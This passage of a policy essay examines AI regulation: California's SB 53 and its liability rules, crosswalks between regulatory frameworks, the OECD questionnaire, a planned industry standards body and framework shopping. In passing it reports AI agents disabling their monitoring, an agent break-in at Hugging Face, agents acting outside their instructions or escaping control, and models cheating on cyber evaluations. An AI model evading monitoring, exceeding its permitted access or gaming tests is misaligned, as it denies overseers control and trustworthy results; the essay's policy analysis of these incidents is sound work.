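A commenter under the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, because silence in interviews and blog posts is safer, particularly when a company's honest view is unpopular. The worry is fair, since frank warnings are usually voluntary. But a large developer can't stay silent in its transparency report, and the law's good-faith exception should cover an executive who gives an honest and reasonable opinion about the danger.

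California's case could discourage candour in another way, because the complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own admissions, including its count of 80 incidents. At his press conference, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The Associated Press reports that he also cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could disable their monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers could decide to count fewer incidents and publish less research.

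California alleges that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading because they left out problems of the kind it later admitted. The state doesn't allege that the admissions themselves were false. A company that had published the admissions without the assurances would be harder to sue for deception, although it could still face the nuisance claim.

Changes in companies' published texts give mixed evidence on whether SB 53 led companies to weaken their commitments. Less than two months after the law made frameworks binding, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop developing models whenever safeguards were inadequate. But Anthropic cited competition between developers, not legal risk, and xAI and Google DeepMind had already weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025, before the law took effect. SB 53 may not have caused Anthropic's change, but it didn't prevent it either, because it required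 the company to publish its new promise and a reason for the change, not to keep the old promise.

In September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's system card to warn that an absence of observed failures did not prove the model reliable. Bonta announced his investigation the same month. Legal pressure may not have caused the revision, since OpenAI also had a recent and very public failure to explain. Still, liability ought to encourage changes like this one, which made the claim weaker and more accurate without removing anything useful to readers.

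Liability probably works best on specific claims that a company is required to make. If a developer must report how many times its models entered other people's systems, using the state's definition, it can't avoid liability by choosing a vaguer word. If it may choose whether to publish the figure, it will often say nothing to avoid a lawsuit. California could therefore get more from SB 53 by adding a few required measurements than by raising the penalty. It could keep the good-faith exception for honest errors in those measurements and deny it to companies that offer general assurances without stating their evidence. A developer would then take a greater legal risk by calling its monitoring "robust" than by reporting that the monitoring caught 75 of 100 planted cases.

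## Connecting rival frameworks: crosswalks, common reports and joint standards bodies

Even if California adopted a clear definition of a reportable incident, a developer could owe other governments different reports on the same event. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that seven more American states have introduced differing bills that borrow from the California and New York laws. Utah's, for example, would also require child protection plans. In November 2026 Australia announced that it would make developers publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly. The law firm Piper Alderman's commentary *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Australia has not yet published a draft law or said which companies it would cover.

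Governments and companies can connect frameworks like these in four ways without merging them:

| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | Someone maps the requirements of one framework onto those of another | The EU and China compared their green taxonomies |
| Common report | A company answers one set of questions for readers who use different frameworks | The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs a questionnaire on AI safety practices |
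| Shared minimum | Everyone accepts a few of the same duties and may add others | Twenty AI companies have promised to publish a safety policy |
| Mutual recognition | Two authorities accept each other's findings | American and European medicines regulators rely on each other's inspections of drug factories |

Only mutual recognition spares a company a second inspection. A crosswalk helps the company see which existing work it can reuse, but the second authority still makes its own decision.

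### How the EU and China matched their green lists

The EU and China began comparing their taxonomies in July 2020 through the International Platform on Sustainable Finance (IPSF), a forum of governments. Officials from the European Commission and China's central bank chaired the work. IPSF's *Common Ground Taxonomy* (2021) analyses 79 activities in six sectors.

The two lists were hard to compare because they were structured differently. The EU sorts activities by environmental objective and sets conditions that any technology can meet. China's catalogue lists 204 approved types of project without assigning them to objectives, and it often names particular technologies. Its entry on green building materials, for instance, calls for outer-wall glass that reduces light pollution, and refers to national standards for the technical details.

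The working group first picked out the Chinese activities that help limit climate change. It then labeled the activities on both lists with codes from the United Nations' industry classification, from which the EU's and China's own industry codes derive, so neither side had to use the other's list as the standard. Some codes were too broad, since wind farms and coal plants both come under electric power generation, so the group added its own subdivisions.

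After choosing the sectors that mattered most for emissions, the group compared the detailed criteria for each activity:

| What the group found | What it did |
|---|---|
| The criteria clearly overlap | Treated the activities as comparable |
| The EU's criteria are narrower, stricter or more detailed | Used the EU's criteria |
| China's criteria are narrower, stricter or more detailed | Used China's criteria |
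| The activities overlap in part | Drew on both sets of criteria |
| The overlap is unclear, or the activities plainly differ | Recorded that it could not match them |

The second and third rows make the crosswalk much more useful than a list of shared topics because they show an investor which side is stricter. A project that meets the stricter criteria should pass the climate test on both lists.

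An activity that meets the matched criteria may still fail the EU taxonomy as a whole. Suppose Cedar, the hypothetical cement maker, buys a wind farm in China that meets them. The crosswalk leaves out the EU's test for significant harm and its minimum safeguards, so if building the wind farm destroyed a wetland, it could pass the crosswalk and fail the EU taxonomy. The group says it left out the harm test because environmental law differs between the two systems. It also left out adaptation to climate change, the other environmental objectives, and whole sectors such as information technology. IPSF warns that the matched activities are not automatically aligned with the EU taxonomy and that the crosswalk has no legal effect.

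Singapore later joined, and a three-way version followed in November 2024. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *The International Platform on Sustainable Finance presents Multi-Jurisdiction Common Ground Taxonomy*, this version maps 110 activities in eight sectors, compared with 72 in seven for the EU-China version of 2022. Adding a third list to the same comparison cannot increase the number of activities all the lists share, so the increase must come from longer lists, more sectors or a different way of counting, and does not show that the three systems are converging.

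Ma Jun, who co-chaired the work for China, says that Chinese issuers have used the crosswalk to label green financial products and that this has cut the cost of cross-border deals (PR Newswire's *Dr. Ma Jun elaborates on Multi-jurisdiction Common Ground Taxonomy during COP*). This is plausible, because an issuer can start from the matched criteria instead of studying a second taxonomy, but the claim comes from one of the people who led the crosswalk's development.

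### Why crosswalks do not chain

A company with a crosswalk from framework A to B, and another from B to C, may be tempted to combine them. Suppose complying with A satisfies 8 of B's 10 requirements, and complying with B satisfies 8 of the 10 matching requirements in C.

| Requirements | Does A meet B's? | Does B meet C's? | Is A certain to meet C's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | No | Yes | No |
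| 3 to 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9 and 10 | Yes | No | No |

A company that follows A can be sure of meeting only 6 of C's requirements, although both crosswalks show an 80% match. It might meet more, because A could be stricter than B on requirements 9 and 10, but the crosswalks don't show that. Each further crosswalk with two gaps can remove two more requirements, so a chain of five crosswalks could leave no guaranteed match.

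A crosswalk that matches rules loosely can hide differences that affect compliance. The German Marshall Fund calls New York's law "almost identical" to California's, and a crosswalk could correctly list both as requiring companies to report serious incidents. But New York allows 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. A company that relied on the crosswalk and reported on the tenth day could comply with California's law but break New York's.

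Comparing every pair of frameworks directly is the safe method, but ten frameworks make 45 pairs. Connecting each framework to one neutral list of topics, as the EU and China did with industry codes, takes only ten mappings. This shows which frameworks cover the same topic, but someone still has to work out which is stricter.

### Automated matching

Language models could do much of this work cheaply. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) tested the idea at the Japan AI Safety Institute. It compared the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with nine other policy documents on a fixed list of 15 activities, such as security, incident reporting and labelling AI-generated content. One model extracted the relevant passages from all ten documents. Five others then compared the passages on each activity and scored their similarity from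 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical).

The scores depended considerably on which model did the comparison. Three AI safety researchers who also scored two of the nine pairs mostly agreed with one another, but the models' scores differed from theirs by 1 to 2 points on average. On this scale, a two-point error turns "limited overlap" into "largely aligned".

The experiment probably understates the problem, because one model extracted the passages that the other models and the researchers worked from. If it missed an important requirement, none of them would have seen it. Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models, which would reduce the effect of any one model's quirks but would not correct mistakes that the models share.

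A similarity score also doesn't show which of two requirements is stricter. If requirement A is stricter than requirement B, following A satisfies B but following B is not enough to satisfy A, and the score is the same either way. The scores can help a lawyer find the passages to read, but they are poor evidence that a company complies.

### A crosswalk for AI incidents

A crosswalk can also show where an existing framework has no suitable category. On 16 October 2026, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions during training or testing. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the practices refer throughout to an established federal cybersecurity framework. A security team that already uses that framework can see which of its controls apply to AI agents.

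The agencies still needed a new definition for incidents in which the AI system causes the trouble, since an ordinary cybersecurity incident involves someone attacking a computer system. Their term, "SI control incident" (SI stands for superintelligence), covers significant actions by the AI system that nobody instructed and that break the operator's controls or limits. Near misses have a separate category.

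The Hugging Face break-in would probably meet this definition, which doesn't require deaths or injuries. The definition would also give developers a common way to count how often they lose control of their agents.

Companies could still dispute individual cases. If an outsider tricks an agent with instructions hidden in a web page, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed and don't count them as a control incident. A company with unclear logs could therefore blame a hidden instruction for something its agent did unprompted.

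### One questionnaire for many companies

In the OECD's voluntary reporting framework, companies answer a questionnaire about how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 agreed in 2023 for developers of advanced AI. The OECD aligned the questionnaire with other risk management systems so that one set of answers would be useful to people who work with different frameworks. Companies that take part must still file whatever California or the EU requires.

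IT-Online reports that participants provide "comparable information" about their practices, but when the answers are free text, mainly the headings are comparable. Suppose the form asks how a company tests its models before release. Alder replies that it "works with leading independent experts", while Birch names a test, a testing organisation and a score. A reader can see that Birch was more open, but can't tell which company tested more thoroughly.

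Software vendors gave vague answers on the fact sheets they filled in for American local governments, so answers like Alder's will probably be common. A few fixed fields would help, such as the number of days outside testers had with the model, whether they could switch off its safeguards, and whether they could publish without the company's approval. Companies could still explain their answers in a text box.

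In May 2026, the OECD released version 2.0 of the questionnaire. It shortened and simplified the questions to suit small and medium-sized firms, and opened the questionnaire to companies that use AI systems as well as those that develop them. The OECD accepts reports at any time and invites companies to update them once a year. More than 50 companies have pledged to complete the framework.

Including a wider range of companies is useful because a hospital chatbot can harm patients through the way its seller set it up, even if the developer of the underlying model was careful. A short form makes it easier to include small firms, which are unlikely to fill in one that takes weeks. But questions general enough for a ten-person start-up will be too general for a company whose models can break into corporate networks. If Alder answers in March and Birch in November, their reports may also describe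 different generations of models. The OECD could keep the short form for everyone and add a detailed section for developers of the most capable models.

The number of pledges is also easy to misread. Fifty companies that promise to fill in a questionnaire have not yet disclosed anything, and most of them could only be using other companies' models.

### Shared minimums

The promise in the table above comes from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on severe risks from advanced AI, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted only twelve companies that had published one, so many signatories had not met even a minimum commitment that required only a document.

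A newer voluntary agreement between the White House and some leading AI companies requires more. According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, each company must set up "robust internal controls", give an internal team the power to run them, have an outside auditor evaluate both, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The Cato Institute, which generally favours light regulation, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break these public promises.

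It also welcomes the fact that each company may choose its own auditor, who needs no government licence. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat is a strong reason to worry about this arrangement. The agreement also lets each company decide which internal controls it needs, so two auditors could both report full compliance after checking entirely different things.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

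Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body that could make such minimums more specific. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards organisation in July 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). On 15 September OpenAI said publicly that it was working with the other two companies to create a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)).

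Most details about the companies' standards body come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Reports conflict on whether it has since launched. OpenAI's September statement confirms only that the companies were working on a standards body.

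The fullest account of the plan is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' voluntary promises into working standards, and set qualifications for auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the US government centre that already does some testing.

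These are useful tasks. If SAFA fixed the number of attempts and the computing budget for the simulated network attack, for example, readers could compare Google's result with OpenAI's. A common incident form would let them compare the companies' counts of agents that escaped control.

SAFA is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Most brokers that deal with the public have to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. The plan for SAFA includes no such supervision, and Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. If SAFA is voluntary, a developer could leave and keep selling its models, whereas a broker expelled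 from FINRA loses much of its business.

The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order won too little support in the Trump administration. 李 reports that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

SAFA's independence will depend heavily on who runs and pays for it. The reported candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Both know the subject very well, but Christiano would be helping to write rules for a company whose parent foundation he helps govern. The companies had not yet approached all the candidates.

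SAFA would also decide which models count as "frontier" and therefore need evaluation. Its planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, though these developers could be included later if their models became stronger. Critics quoted by 李 fear that the standards could become a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing them. It is at least as serious a danger that the standards could be too weak, since three companies that must all agree on a rule may settle for one that none of them finds inconvenient.

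### Government work on best practice

A public body can develop standards without depending on the companies' consent. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its view of which technical practices advanced AI developers most urgently need and how it would develop them with industry. AISI has tested models from several developers, so it can try out a proposed practice on competing models before recommending it.

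It also works through the international network of government AI institutes, which met in Seoul in 2026 to continue documenting good evaluation practices. A government is more likely to trust another's results if both used the same procedure, though agreement on methods would not commit any government to a danger threshold.

### When one government accepts another's report

California's SB 53 already allows one-way recognition of federal incident-reporting standards. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards are equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California treats the developer as having met the state's reporting duty. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law.

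This is a good design because the company avoids filing a second report but is still subject to the state's penalties. The office has to judge equivalence carefully, though. The federal practices of October 2026 define incidents more broadly than California does, but they are voluntary, and a broader definition doesn't help the state if companies can report late or not at all.

Countries are further from recognizing each other's model tests. Britain's AISI and the US CAISI have jointly evaluated models, most recently the Chinese model Kimi K3. A joint test gives both governments the same evidence, and neither has to rely on work it took no part in. But a government can lose access to models for political reasons. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British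 testers until an American review was complete. AISI said that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

In October the British AI minister said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If Britain accepted American results whenever it lost access, it would rely on tests it could not check.

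### Choosing the easiest framework

A company that can choose among several frameworks can choose a different one for each danger. Suppose Alder's model completes the simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and students who use it score 1.5 times as high on a biology task as students without it. Two hypothetical frameworks set different thresholds:

| | Alder's result | Framework X's threshold | Framework Y's threshold |
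|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Biology | 1.5 times | 2 times | 1.3 times |

Alder's model crosses the hacking threshold under X and the biology threshold under Y. But Alder can report hacking under Y and biology under X, and announce that its model is "below the thresholds of recognised safety frameworks". Each result is accurate, although the model fails both frameworks. Alder should have to name one framework before testing and apply all of it.

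Claims of "alignment" are even easier to make, because a company can usually declare itself aligned with a voluntary framework without anyone checking. In October 2026, the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched schemes that provide an outside check. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, BSI will assess how a company manages the risks of an AI product, using one American and one international framework together, and companies that pass will get a certificate naming both. The certificate is stronger evidence than a company's own claim of alignment, but it does not replace any assessment required by law.

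BSI's scheme for high-risk biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, follows the procedure in the EU's AI Act. BSI is not yet authorised to issue certificates under the Act, so for now the scheme only helps companies prepare for certification. A company could truthfully advertise that BSI had "assessed its system under the procedure in the EU AI Act", and many customers would think the system was legally certified.

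The third trick is to cite a partial match as a full one. Caixin's *With an Eye on Cross-Border Investment, China and EU Craft Joint Standards* (2021) described the EU-China crosswalk as a set of "mutually recognized standards". The crosswalk itself stated that it created no common taxonomy and that the member governments had not formally endorsed it. Caixin had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, but the seller of a green bond could quote the article to imply that European authorities had accepted the bond.

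An AI developer could make the same claim about the American incident practices. It could truthfully say "We follow the cybersecurity framework to which the government's AI practices are mapped" without having adopted any of the practices for AI agents. Publishing the unmatched requirements beside the matched ones would prevent most of this, because "We meet 8 of the 10 requirements, and here are the other two" is much harder to misread than "aligned".

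### The case for keeping rival frameworks

A single world standard would end this shopping around, but it could also spread one group's mistakes to every developer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus and argues that most AI-specific risk standards predate today's general-purpose systems. The measurements are also in doubt. AISI reported in 2026 that letting a model use more computation changes how capable it appears, and that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

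Rival frameworks can cover risks that a single shared one might miss. OpenAI's framework has a threshold for hacking, which Anthropic's policy lacks. If every developer had copied Anthropic's policy, none would have had a hacking threshold, and critics would have had no working alternative to point to.

The argument is weaker if Alder and Birch run different tests as well as using different thresholds, because outsiders then can't compare the results to see which approach works better. It would make sense to standardise the tests and reports first and let the thresholds differ for longer. If Alder has to publish "3 of 10 attempts" and "1.5 times", along with how it ran the tests, readers can judge the results by framework X, framework Y or the common thresholds that Anterola and colleagues propose.

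Some differences between frameworks don't stem from unsettled science. California and New York, for example, set different deadlines for reporting incidents. The two states could agree on one now, since keeping both would teach people little about AI risk.
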